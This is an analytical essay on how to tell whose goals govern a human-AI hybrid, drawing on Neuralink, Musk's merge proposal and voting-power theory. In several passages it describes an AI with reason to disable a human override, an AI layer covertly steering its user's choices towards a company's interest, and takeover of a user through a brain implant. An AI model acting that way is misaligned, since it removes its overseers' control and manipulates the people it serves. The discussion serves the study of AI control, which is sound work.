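# Whose Goals Govern a Composite Agent

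## Composite agents, their components and their goals

A composite agent is a system that acts as one agent and has parts to which an observer can also ascribe goals. These parts are its components. A company, for example, signs a contract as a single party even though its departments have different goals, and a couple buys a house together. A person with an AI system wired to their brain would send a message or accept a job as one agent, though both the person and the AI system might have influenced the choice. A composite that consists of a person and an AI system is called a hybrid. A component's goals govern the composite when they determine what it does.

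Economists, philosophers and neuroscientists have studied composite agents for decades, mostly committees, firms and human brains. They disagree about when one part is in charge and about whether "the goals of the whole" means anything beyond the goals of the parts.

### Goals, preferences, beliefs and expected utility

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about or keep. Most agents have several goals and have to trade them off, so decision theory, the formal study of choice, starts from preferences. To prefer one outcome to another is to rank it higher when choosing. Someone who wants to reach work quickly prefers a 20-minute journey to a 40-minute one, and a 40-minute journey to a 90-minute one. A utility function represents such a ranking by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. A belief is the agent's view of how things are or will be, and decision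 theorists express its strength as a probability.

Expected utility brings the two together. For each action the agent takes every way things might turn out, multiplies the utility of that result by its probability, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here *a* is the action, *s* runs over the possible states of the world, *p(s)* is the probability the agent gives to each state, and *u(a, s)* is the utility of taking that action in that state. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest total.

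Suppose the train always takes 40 minutes, while the bus takes 20 on a clear road and 90 in a jam, and let utility be minus the travel time in minutes. A commuter who gives a jam a probability of 0.2 expects the bus to take 34 minutes and chooses it. One who gives a jam a probability of 0.4 expects the bus to take 48 minutes and chooses the train. The two commuters have the same goal, so two components can disagree about what to do even when their goals don't conflict. An observer who sees someone board the train cannot tell whether that person considers a jam too likely or simply prefers trains.

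Under these definitions, which don't refer to experience, a machine has a preference if its choices fit a ranking.

### Components and tools

A component differs from a tool in that an observer can describe its behaviour as pursuing a goal of its own. Some brain implants are components, some are tools, and some are borderline cases.

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. As Ashlee Vance recounts in *The Merge*, a robot sewed electrode threads into his motor cortex, where they pick up the activity of nearby neurons. When Arbaugh thinks about where a cursor should go, software moves it there. The software may do this well or badly, but it is a tool, and we gain nothing by crediting it with a goal.

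In October 2026 Kenneth, a later participant with the motor neurone disease ALS, used the implant to give tasks to an AI agent. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), he imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent built on the AI model Grok carries it out on his computer. He supplies one sentence and the AI works out the steps, whereas a user controlling a cursor has to direct each small movement, of which a task can take dozens or more, and watch throughout.

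One way to classify such a system is to change its circumstances and see what stays constant. If a web page fails to load and the agent finds another route to the same video, describing it as pursuing a goal helps predict what it will do. This alone does not make the agent a component, because the goal may have come from the user, just as the person who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees chooses the temperature it maintains when a window is open. The agent becomes a component when it keeps pursuing a goal the user did not supply. For example, its training might have left it inclined to prolong every session, even for users who wanted to finish. A demonstration in which Grok opens YouTube on request cannot show whether the agent has such a goal, because the result is what the user requested.

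The line is therefore one of degree, and a system can cross it without any change to the hardware.

### Musk's proposal to merge with AI

Musk did much to popularize the idea of a human-AI hybrid that is one agent. Tim Urban interviewed him and set out his reasoning in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (Wait But Why, 2017). Musk expects AI to far surpass human abilities, and he fears systems whose objectives conflict with human interests. He argues that such an AI is more likely to turn on people the more separate it is from them, so he proposes removing the separation.

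Urban describes the brain as having two layers that people experience directly: the limbic system, which he associates with hunger, fear and anger, and the cortex, which thinks and plans. An implant linked to a personal AI system would add a third layer, and Musk thinks it conceivable that this layer "feels like it’s part of you". Urban points out that people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". Someone whose AI layer solved a problem would likewise say "I got it", and a disagreement with the AI over a plan at work would feel like thinking the plan through. Urban admits that he struggles to hold on to this idea. One night it made sense to him that the AI would simply be him, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he was again picturing an outside system that talked to him.

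Musk proposes to get from the second picture to the first by increasing bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between brain and machine each second. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Elon Musk*, that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day, far too slow to keep up with a fast AI. He thinks more bandwidth would integrate the person and the machine more closely. When Urban objected that a machine would still think much faster than any person, Musk granted that bandwidth would not solve every problem and called the plan "directionally correct".

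Robbo's *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021) quotes a 2016 interview in which Musk said that widespread merging with AI would solve the control problem (keeping powerful AI under human direction) because "we are the AI collectively".

The proposal still attracts people and money. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026) that it was backing a brain-interface laboratory co-founded by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a personal capacity. Naomi Bashkansky, in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), quotes what Musk told Urban and imagines an AI that by 2035 feels like another limb. The devices are at a much earlier stage. In November 2026 US regulators cleared Neuralink to start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application for approval. Hollie Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves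 Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had by then worked with a little over 30 participants and that the implant remained investigational.

### What "merging" leaves unspecified

Émile Torres notes in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that Altman has used “merge” for anything from close friendship with a chatbot to uploading a brain to the cloud. Robbo distinguishes merging from two simpler uses of brain interfaces, making people smarter and collecting brain data to train AI, and finds it unclear what merging would add to these uses.

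The fullest criticism is *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021) by the pseudonymous writer niplav, who searched for a public explanation of how merging would work and found none. niplav then tried to describe how it might work. In one version, the person rates possible outcomes through the implant and the AI looks for ways to reach the ones rated highest. In another, the person takes over part of the AI's thinking, such as long-term planning, and leaves the short-term steps to the AI. In a third, the person can overwrite the AI's choice of action at any moment.

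Whose goals govern depends on the arrangement. Under the first, the person's ratings set the target, provided that the machine reads them correctly and has no other target. Under the third, the person makes the final decision only while the override works, and niplav points out that a machine that maximises its own objective has a reason to disable it. An advocate of merging who does not say which version is meant omits the detail that matters most for control.

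niplav's other complaint is that most versions amount to faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback or inspect its workings, and an implant would let the same person do so more quickly. If it doubles the speed of human supervision, an AI that becomes twice as fast cancels the gain. This seems right about supervision. It is less convincing as a description of everything an implant could do, since a device that writes to the brain does something no keyboard can, and niplav relies on exactly this when warning that a misaligned AI with such access could take over its user. But then the one new power in the arrangement belongs to the machine.

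niplav also calls the comparison with the limbic system leaky, because the limbic system is not a cleverer optimiser than the cortex with different goals. That objection tells against Urban's version, where the AI resembles hunger in being felt as "I". Musk draws the analogy the other way up: the AI would stand to the cortex as the cortex stands to the limbic system. He told Fridman that the cortex is much the smarter of the two and yet works largely to keep the limbic system happy, so that a benign AI might likewise treat humans as a "source of will". The example does show that the cleverer part need not govern. It does not show that a fast connection is what keeps the cortex in service. The two grew up in one body and live or die together, which is not true of a person and an AI system running in a data centre. Musk's own qualification, that this is what a benign AI might do, assumes the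 good behaviour that merging was meant to secure.

### Feeling like one agent

Suppose that merging succeeded on Musk's terms, and two people each had an AI layer that felt like part of the self. One person's AI searches for the plan that best serves what she cares about, while the other's searches for the plan that best serves the company that built it. Both AIs present their plans in the same way, so both people have the experience Urban describes, in which a solution arrives and they say "I got it". Neither can tell from that experience whether their own goals or the company's determined the action.

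Urban comes close to this point elsewhere in his essay. Among the dangers of brain interfaces, he lists a hacker who changes someone's thoughts or vote without the person knowing. He treats this as a security problem for a future industry to solve. Yet a layer with its own objective could do the same thing without an intruder, and the more it felt like part of the self, the less reason its owner would have to check for this. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe how AI models that interpret brain signals in real time could do it. A model that reads the preparatory activity before a movement, in order to guide a robotic arm smoothly, has the kind of access it would need to nudge a choice towards a third party's interest within milliseconds, before the user is aware of deciding. They present this as a risk, and stress that today's models cannot decode arbitrary thoughts and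 need a cooperative user even for rough guesses at intended words.

A machine can exert this sort of influence by interpreting brain signals, without writing to the brain. OpenAI expects brain interfaces to depend on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals, and when the signal is incomplete, the AI has to fill in the rest. A 2017 reply to Musk in The Conversation pointed out that a machine reading someone's thoughts must decide which of them to discard as fleeting or as unconscious bias. Bashkansky gives an example set in 2027, in which the narrator wears a headband that decodes her thoughts and automatically sends them to a coding agent. While making coffee, she briefly recalls what she wants to say to a job candidate over lunch the next day. The agent treats this as a prompt, decides that a certain chart should be updated first, and starts work on it. Bashkansky presents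 the scene as pleasant, and the chart may well be useful, but the narrator never chose to update it.

The Grok demonstration has the same structure. 凤凰网 attributes the agent's appeal to how it gets around the bandwidth limit: it turns one imagined sentence into a long series of operations without extra electrodes. This is nearly the reverse of what Musk forecast in 2017, because the person sends less detail for each result and the machine decides more of it.

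The inference also fails in the other direction, because an assistant can feel entirely foreign and still do exactly what its user wants, as a good translator does. Implant users' reports about control are evidence about their experience, but finding out whose goals govern requires testing how the action came about and what would have changed it.

### A person, a machine and a working day

We will use one example throughout. A person P and a machine M form a hybrid and together decide how many hours to work each day, from 0 to 10. P's ideal is 4 hours. M's objective is best served by 10 hours regardless of what P wants, which makes M a component rather than a tool. If they don't agree, the hybrid works 0 hours by default.

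Each judges an outcome only by its distance from its own ideal. With *h* for the number of hours, the utilities are

u_P(h) = −|h − 4| and u_M(h) = −|h − 10|

so that 0 is the best score either can get.

| Hours worked | P's distance from its ideal | M's distance from its ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 |

P and M both prefer more hours up to 4. Beyond 4, each hour that brings M closer to its ideal takes P an hour further from its own. The midpoint, 7, is not necessarily fairer than any other compromise, because the set-up does not establish that being an hour from their ideal matters equally to both.

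Suppose the hybrid works 7 hours, and P says afterwards that it felt like a good day to get things done. P may have changed its mind for reasons of its own. M may also have chosen what P could consider, or P may have accepted 7 because it feared ending up with 0, which is further from its ideal. Later sections vary who proposes the hours, who may refuse a proposal, and who knows more.

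## Four tests of whose goals govern

Saying that P's goals governed the hybrid's 7-hour day could mean that P wrote the target M worked towards, that P could have called the day off, that P's wishes affected the hours, or that P got its way in a disagreement with M. These are all reasonable meanings of "govern", and a component can meet one without meeting the others.

### The tests

Take a composite that has to pick one option from a set, with components that each rank the options by their own goals.

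- Objective test: a component governs if it supplied the standard by which the composite compares the options.
- Veto test: a component governs if it can block whatever the others want and so leave the default in place.
- Explanation test: a component governs if the composite would have chosen differently had that component's preferences been different and everything else the same.
- Conflict test: a component governs if the composite does what it wants when the components want different things.

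The explanation test needs a limit on which hypothetical preferences count. It is fair to ask what would have happened if P had wanted 5 hours instead of 4. But if P had wanted to burn down the office, the outcome would have changed under almost any arrangement.

The tests agree in simple arrangements. For example, if M carries out P's instruction to work 4 hours and cannot refuse, P governs under all four. They disagree in the following cases.

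- Factory site: a board tells a manager to pick the more profitable of two sites, and keeps the right to reject the pick. Only the manager has seen the figures. The northern site would earn more, but the manager lives in the south, recommends the southern site, and would have found an argument for it whatever the board had asked for. The board approves.
- Override: M plans the hybrid's day to suit its own objective and picks 10 hours. P uses an override and the hybrid works 4.
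- Averaging: software takes the average of the two ideals, which is 7 hours, and neither component can refuse the result.
- Shift accepted: an employer offers a 7-hour shift, and the hybrid takes it only if P and M both agree. Both do, because each is closer to its ideal at 7 hours than at 0.
- House unsold: a couple can sell their house only if both sign. A buyer makes an offer and neither signs.

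| Case | Objective test | Veto test | Explanation test | Conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory site | Board | Board | Manager | Manager |
| Override | M | P | P | P |
| Averaging | Neither | Neither | Both | Neither |
| Shift accepted | Neither | Both | Both | No verdict |
| House unsold | Neither | Both | Neither | No verdict |

The factory case is a problem for using formal authority as a test. The board wrote the objective and could have said no, but as long as it wanted a factory, the manager's preferences determined the location. In the override case, M's objective affects the plan but not the result, because P would have cut the day to 4 hours whether M had picked 10 or 9 hours.

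The shift and the house fall under the same rule, which requires both parties to agree. When both say yes, either could have changed the outcome by refusing, but when both say no, neither could have changed it by agreeing alone. Whether a party made the difference therefore depends on what the other party did as well as on the rule.

### Why outcomes are not enough

Suppose two hybrids each work 4 hours a day. P sets the hours in one, while the other has an employer who offers only 4-hour shifts. Their time sheets are identical, and P is equally content with both.

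Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), made the same point with traffic. He imagined standing on a street corner and "commanding" every driver to keep to the right. They all do, and nobody would credit him with power over them. A policeman who turns the traffic left when it would have gone straight on does have power. Dahl, a political scientist, concluded that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". He measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

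power of A over B = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so Dahl's power over whether the student reads it is 0.98. A polite request leaves the chance at 1 in 100, so a teacher who can only ask has no power over this.

This is close to the explanation test, except that Dahl varies what A does rather than what a component wants. His measure can also be negative, which exposes a gap in the explanation test. Suppose a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the request reliably makes the boy go swimming instead. The father's wishes make a difference every time, but in the wrong direction. Nobody would say that his goals govern, so a component should pass the explanation test only if the outcome moves towards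 what it wants.

Dahl ran into the trouble with outcomes when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence, using recorded votes from 1946 to 1954. They compared how often the Senate passed measures a senator had supported with how often it passed measures he had opposed. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote and joined it would have ranked at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Solving it requires observing what senators did before the vote, and he thought such observations were rarely available.

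Timing helps for the same reason. Dahl describes a company president whose top officials immediately comply with his new policies, but an investigation finds that every one of those policies came from the head of sales. In a log, the hours P approved would exactly match the hours the hybrid worked, whether P led M or M led P.

When the outcome is a quantity, the explanation test can also measure how much each player affects it. Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, treat a player's power as how sensitive the outcome is to that player. If the working day is the average of P's and M's ideals, moving either ideal by an hour moves the day by half an hour. P and M are therefore equally powerful in this sense, even though neither gets the day it wants.

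### Decisiveness and luck

The political philosopher Brian Barry asked in 1980 whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. Together they make up success, which is the probability of getting what you want:

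success = decisiveness + luck

Power, for Barry, is a further matter: someone has more of it the more opposition they can overcome.

*Success versus decisiveness* (Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano, 2004) gives the equation a precise form for voting. A voter is successful if the result matches their vote. A successful voter is also decisive if the result would have gone the other way had they voted differently. Luck is success without decisiveness. In a simple example, two voters, A and B, vote on a proposal that passes only if both vote yes, and the four patterns of votes are equally likely.

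| A's vote | B's vote | Result | A successful? | A decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Fails | No | No |
| No | Yes | Fails | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Fails | Yes | No |

A gets its way in three patterns out of four, so its success is 3/4. It is decisive in two, which gives 1/2, and lucky in one, which gives 1/4. The same holds for B.

In this example, twice the success equals one plus the decisiveness. That is true of every voting rule when all patterns are equally likely, and some theorists took it to mean that success and decisiveness were the same thing on different scales. Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano prove that the relation holds for every rule only under that assumption. The two-voter case shows why. A is decisive exactly when B votes yes, so if B votes yes half the time, A's decisiveness is 1/2 however the two votes are related. But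 A's success ranges from 1/2 if they always disagree to 1 if they always agree.

The difference between getting what one wants and having influence over the outcome matters a good deal here, because the components of one agent are likely to have related preferences. If an assistant has learned to like what its user likes, the user will get what they want very often without having any more influence.

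*On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction* (van den Brink and Steffen, 2012) separates the luck of someone who acts without being decisive from the luck of someone who never acts. The second kind can arise when decisions are made in stages. Suppose M screens every proposal and passes on only those it likes, and P then accepts or rejects them. If each likes half the proposals, independently of the other, P decides half of them and gets its way on every one. M drops the other half, and P would have rejected half of those anyway. P therefore gets what it wants 3/4 of the time, as in the voting example, but here the lucky quarter consists of proposals it never saw. If P looks back at only the decisions it took part in, it will find that it always prevailed.

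### Lukes's objections

The political theorist Steven Lukes argues that power can work by shaping what people want. He and LaDawn Haglund direct their criticism mainly at Keith Dowding, who built on Barry's distinction and described capitalists as "systematically lucky" because society's structure gives them much of what they want without their having to act.

Lukes and Haglund's main complaint is that luck explains nothing. Winning a lottery once may be luck, but if outcomes match a group's interests year after year, there must be a reason. In the case of capitalists, they argue, governments' electoral prospects depend on investment, so businesses constrain politicians simply by carrying on as usual. This influence would count as luck under Barry's formula, which measures what someone gains by trying. Lukes and Haglund see no reason to exclude inaction from power. They say the United States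 showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto protocol on climate change.

They also object to judging power at a single moment. People who win open conflicts can use their position to change the rules, and later come to control which issues arise. An analyst who looks only at this later stage sees a structure that favours them and calls it luck. Over time the losers may even stop wanting what they lost, through resignation or because others control what they hear.

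The arithmetic still holds, since "luck" in the voting example only means success without decisiveness. But the word can mislead a careless reader, because the calculation takes the probabilities of the votes as inputs and doesn't show where they came from. If A and B always agree because A spent last year persuading B, half of A's success still counts as luck, even though A worked for it.

Dowding has a reasonable answer to part of this. He says that capitalists who are merely lucky will be unable to respond when someone challenges their interests, while powerful ones will respond. This test would identify a powerful group that stays quiet because it has no need to act, but it doesn't help when people's wants have changed so much that nobody mounts a challenge. For such cases, Lukes and Haglund appeal to people's interests rather than their current wants, and they accept that judging those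 interests involves values. One can at least imagine arguing that sleep or friends are in P's interests, but it is much harder to say what M's interests would be apart from its objective.

### Dictators, vetoers and degrees

Social choice theory studies rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one, and its concept of a dictator defines exactly what it means for a single component to be in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) defines a dictator as an individual for whom the collective ranking places one option strictly above another whenever that individual strictly prefers it. This has to hold for every pair of options and every combination of individual rankings that the rule must handle. Others can make a difference only where the dictator is indifferent.

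The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule for combining individual rankings that meets four conditions must have a dictator. The conditions are that the rule accepts any individual rankings, always produces a consistent ranking, follows unanimous strict preferences, and compares two options using only people's preferences between those two.

Whether someone counts as a dictator depends on what "every combination" includes. The encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that decides by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always form a majority. He therefore meets the definition of a dictator, even though, like Dahl's chameleon, he has no influence over anyone. He no longer meets it if the rule has to handle every possible combination of rankings, including those where he stands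 alone.

A vetoer is weaker than a dictator. Ferejohn and Grether (1977), in *Some new impossibility theorems*, describe an individual whose strict preference for x over y guarantees that the collective ranks x at least as high as y. Such a vetoer can stop the collective from ranking y above x but, unlike a dictator, can't make it rank x above y. Unlike the veto in the working-day example, this veto does not leave a particular default in place.

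Let P and M both be vetoers, and let the hybrid strictly prefer one option to another only if both of them do. It then prefers 4 hours to 2, because both P and M do. It treats 7 as tied with both 2 and 4, because M prefers 7 to both and P prefers both to 7. Two vetoers can therefore share control without either being a dictator, but the hybrid's preferences don't form a single ranking, because 7 ties with both 2 and 4 even though 4 beats 2.

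So an individual can govern without being a dictator, and a veto can cover only some decisions. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) studies rules that meet most of Arrow's conditions and never produce a cycle of strict preferences. When there are more options than individuals, some individual must be able to veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100%.

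One component can gain influence without another losing any, so percentages, such as P governing 60% and M the rest, can misrepresent degrees of control. Felsenthal and Machover (2005), in *Voting power measurement*, warn against treating influence as a share of a fixed total. When three people decide by majority and all votes are equally likely, each person is decisive half the time, for a total of 3/2. Under a unanimity rule, each is decisive a quarter of the time, for a total of 3/4.

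Control can also vary by subject matter. In Dahl's rankings, Senator Millikin stood near the top on tax and economic policy but in the lowest group on foreign policy, while Senator George ranked high on both. Dahl thought it meaningless to compare power across subjects without first deciding why the subjects should count as comparable. In a hybrid, M might govern the route to work and P the choice of job, and a single overall verdict would be no better than describing that division.

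Dividing up subjects has a limit, however. The economist Amartya Sen proved that giving each individual a domain in which their preferences prevail can conflict with following unanimous preferences. Suppose a report can go out under P's name, under M's name or not at all. P decides between signing it and not sending it, and M decides between the same two options for itself. P would most like not to send the report, but would rather sign it than let M sign it. M would most like P to sign it, but would rather sign it than not send it. The hybrid therefore ranks not sending the report above P signing it, as P prefers, P signing it above M signing it, as both prefer, and M signing it above not sending it, as M prefers. These preferences run in a circle, so the hybrid has no best option.

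### When goals conflict

The conflict test is an old idea. Who Rules America's *studying power* quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of people to realise their will "even against the resistance of others". The test is attractive because conflict distinguishes a leader from a chameleon, who merely goes along with others.

The hybrid's choices show whose goals govern only when P and M want different things. If the hybrid can choose only 0, 2 or 4 hours, P and M both want 4, so a year of such days would give no evidence about which would prevail if a 10-hour day became possible.

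The test must also include conflicts in which P wants to depart from the default and conflicts in which M does. Suppose the employer offers shifts of various lengths, and the agent works a shift only if both components agree to it. P prefers 0 hours to any shift longer than 8, while M prefers any shift to none. Whenever they disagree, P refuses and prevails. M has the same veto but has never had reason to use it. If M came to prefer idle days, it would prevail whenever P wanted to work. A unanimity rule favours whichever component likes the default better, so it isn't enough to watch conflicts in which the same component always wants change.

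A harder problem is that the arrangement may not last. In the override case P wins every conflict, but M has a reason to disable the override, as niplav pointed out. That reason gets stronger the more often P intervenes. P's record of winning looked like evidence of control, but it also reflects how much M would gain by ending that control. Let *q* be the probability, as M sees it, that P will cut a 10-hour day to 4. With the override in place, M expects to lose 6*q* hours a day from its ideal of 10, so removing the override is worth that much to M, minus any drawbacks or risks of removing it. Before those are subtracted, the gain ranges from nothing if P never intervenes to 6 hours a day if P always does.

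niplav concludes that merging a person with an AI helps only if the AI already shares the person's goals or is not a maximiser. That follows if M foresees the override, can do something about it and cares only about the hours worked. An M that took no account of its own controls when planning would lack the reason, and an M that had the reason might still lack the means. Nor is the reasoning peculiar to machines. Lukes and Haglund cite the political scientist Paul Pierson, who observes that people with political power often use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour. P could likewise use today's control to make the override harder to remove.

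The conflict test should therefore cover disputes about the arrangement itself as well as disputes within it. If M wanted to remove the override and P wanted to keep it, the outcome would depend on who controls the software that runs it, and a record of hours worked can't show who that is.

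## Proposing and vetoing in a joint decision

P and M must agree on the hours, or the hybrid works 0 hours. This rule doesn't specify who makes the offer or whether the other side can make a counteroffer. In the working-day example, these details can change the result by 4 hours.

### One offer, yes or no

The standard model of such decisions comes from the politics of public spending. In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that residents cannot hold out for the budget they like best, because only officials can propose one. Their model has four steps.

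1. The law fixes a default, such as zero spending or last year's budget.
2. A single agenda setter proposes one level of spending. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows every voter's preferences.
3. Each voter has an ideal level and likes other levels less the further they lie from it in either direction. Voters compare the proposal only with the default, and vote yes if it is at least as good.
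4. If a majority votes yes, the proposal takes effect. Otherwise the default does, and there is no second vote.

The setter therefore looks for the highest budget that a majority likes at least as much as the default. If the default is at or above the median voter's ideal, which has as many voters' ideals above it as below it, no higher budget can pass and the setter keeps the default. If the default is below that ideal, lowering the default raises the approved budget or leaves it unchanged.

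Now let M be the setter and P the only voter. P accepts any day that is no further from 4 hours than the default. With a default of 0, P accepts anything up to 8 hours, so M proposes 8. P gains nothing from the agreement, because 0 and 8 are both 4 hours from its ideal, while M goes from 10 hours away from its ideal to 2. With a default of 2, P accepts at most 6 hours, so M proposes 6. With a default of 4, P refuses every change.

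P's preferences still have a large effect on the result. With a default of 0, M's best offer is twice P's ideal, so if P came to want 4.5 hours, M would offer 9. But if M's ideal fell from 10 hours to 9, the offer would stay at 8. Napel and Widgrén's sensitivity measure, applied to small changes like these, would assign all the power to P, even though P gains nothing from the bargain.

### The power of the default

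P's veto guarantees only that P does no worse than the default, so whoever sets the default also has power over the outcome. When P proposes and M can veto, M accepts any day at least as long as the default. P can therefore get its ideal of 4 hours whenever the default is 4 hours or less.

| Default | Result if M proposes and P can veto | Result if P proposes and M can veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
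| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Who proposes matters only when the default is below 4 hours, where both components want a longer day. From 4 hours up, any change that helps one hurts the other, so the hybrid stays at the default whoever proposes. If either component could choose the default, P would choose 4 and M would choose 10, and each would get that number in either column. In this example, a component gains more from choosing the default than from making the offer.

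The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model cannot choose the default, but they consider which default it would want. Congress was then debating "zero-base" reviews, which were meant to cut waste by making federal programmes justify their whole budget every five years. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that the reviews could instead strengthen the agencies, at least where most legislators wanted a programme to continue, because legislators who must choose between a large budget and none will accept the large one. Similarly, if M could choose only among defaults of 0, 2 and 4, it would choose 0, even though that is the worst of the three for M if P refuses.

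They also found that voters can be better off if the setter may impose some taxes without asking them. In the hybrid, suppose M may impose 2 hours of work without P's approval. The default rises from 0 hours to 2, so M can no longer threaten P with an idle day, and the working day falls from 8 hours to 6.

Another of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. But if the old bridge is bad enough, a majority of the three voters will approve a new one so large that all three would prefer a smaller one.

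Oregon's school budget rules offered a way to test the model. School boards could spend up to a legal limit without a vote, and the limit grew by 6% a year from a base related to the district's spending in 1916. Districts therefore had very different defaults, many of them zero. If the setter's monopoly matters, districts with a low base should later spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one; otherwise, the base should make no difference. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the test when they published the model.

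The model also assumes that the setter knows what voters will accept. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, lists the distribution of information among the things one has to specify before predicting an outcome. Suppose M isn't sure whether P's ideal is 4 hours or 3. With a default of 0, a P with an ideal of 3 accepts at most 6 hours. M can offer 6, which P will certainly accept, and end up 4 hours from its own ideal. Or it can offer 8 and risk a refusal. If *r* is the probability that P's ideal is 4, an offer of 8 leaves M at an expected distance of

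2*r* + 10(1 − *r*) = 10 − 8*r*

which is less than 4 only if *r* is above 0.75. As long as M is less than 75% sure, a P who really wants 4 hours works 6 instead of 8. An implant that let M read P's preferences would cost P those 2 hours without touching P's veto.

### Votes in sequence

When a composite's components decide by majority, a setter can also make a series of proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and a setter who does not vote. With three voters, the rankings could be as follows.

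| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The initial default is *z*. In each round the setter proposes a policy, and the winner of the vote becomes the default for the next round. The policy that wins the last round takes effect.

Suppose first that the voters are short-sighted and treat each vote as the last. The setter proposes *y*, which beats *z* by two votes to one. Then she proposes *x*, which beats *y*, and finally *w*, which beats *x*. She gets her favourite policy, and all three voters like it less than *z*, the policy they started with.

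McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that such chains are normal when policies differ along several dimensions. A series of majority votes can then generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including policies that every voter likes less than some alternative. In practice the setter may have less freedom. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that majority votes can move policy towards the centre of the voters' ideal policies much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre.

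Far-sighted voters are harder to lead. Suppose the setter announces the same list, *y*, *x*, *w*, and has to keep to it. The voters can see that accepting *x* in the second round would lead to *w*. Since a majority prefers *y* to *w*, they accept *y* and then refuse to go further.

In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981) and later work, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found that in this kind of voting, a setter with a fixed list can't reach any policy that the default "covers". Policy *a* covers policy *b* if a majority prefers *a* to *b* and every policy that beats *a* also beats *b*. Here *z* covers *w*, because *z* beats *w* and so does *y*, the only policy that beats *z*. But *z* does not cover *x*, because *y* loses to *x*. The setter can therefore get *x* by announcing *x* for the first round and *y* for the second. If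 the voters reject *x*, *y* will beat *z* in the second round. A majority prefers *x* to *y*, so the voters accept *x*, even though a majority would rather have kept *z*.

Shepsle and Weingast's limit applies to agendas in which each proposal competes with the current default. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that legislatures often use other kinds, which give the setter more influence even over strategic voters.

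Ali and colleagues drop the fixed list. Their setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote, so she can adapt, but she can't commit in advance to a proposal she will later regret. Everyone looks ahead, so the outcome of a three-round game is found by working backward from the last round.

- With one round left, the setter proposes the policy she likes best among those that beat the default. That turns *z* into *y*, *y* into *x*, and *x* into *w*.
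- With two rounds left, a default of *z* leads to *x*, and a default of *y* leads to *w*.
- With three rounds left and a default of *z*, she proposes *y*. If it passes, the final outcome will be *w*. If it fails, the outcome will be *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote for *y*.

Voter 1 votes for *y* despite ranking it last. The same two voters then approve *x* and *w*, and the setter gets her favourite policy even though the voters foresaw every step. All three voters would have been better off rejecting every proposal, but they cannot commit to that, because voters 2 and 3 would accept *y* if *z* were still in place at the last round.

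The setter succeeds here because the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for every policy other than her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues prove that when the number of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, she gets her favourite from any default, with enough rounds, if and only if this condition holds. In the standard model, where voters prefer policies closer to their ideals, the condition almost always holds if policies have three or more dimensions. It also holds for many problems in which a proposal can shift money or other benefits between people. It usually fails when the only question is how much of one thing to have, such as hours of work.

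The result also requires a deadline. If the setter can always make another proposal, she can only get from *z* to *y* in the same example, because a majority prefers *y* to *w* and the voters know that leaving *y* leads to *w*. A deadline makes her last offer final, which is why Ali and colleagues think a setter may benefit from creating one.

### What a single veto changes

Manipulability fails if even one voter has a veto and a different favourite policy from the setter's. When the default is that voter's favourite, the setter can't offer anything the voter would prefer, so the default stays.

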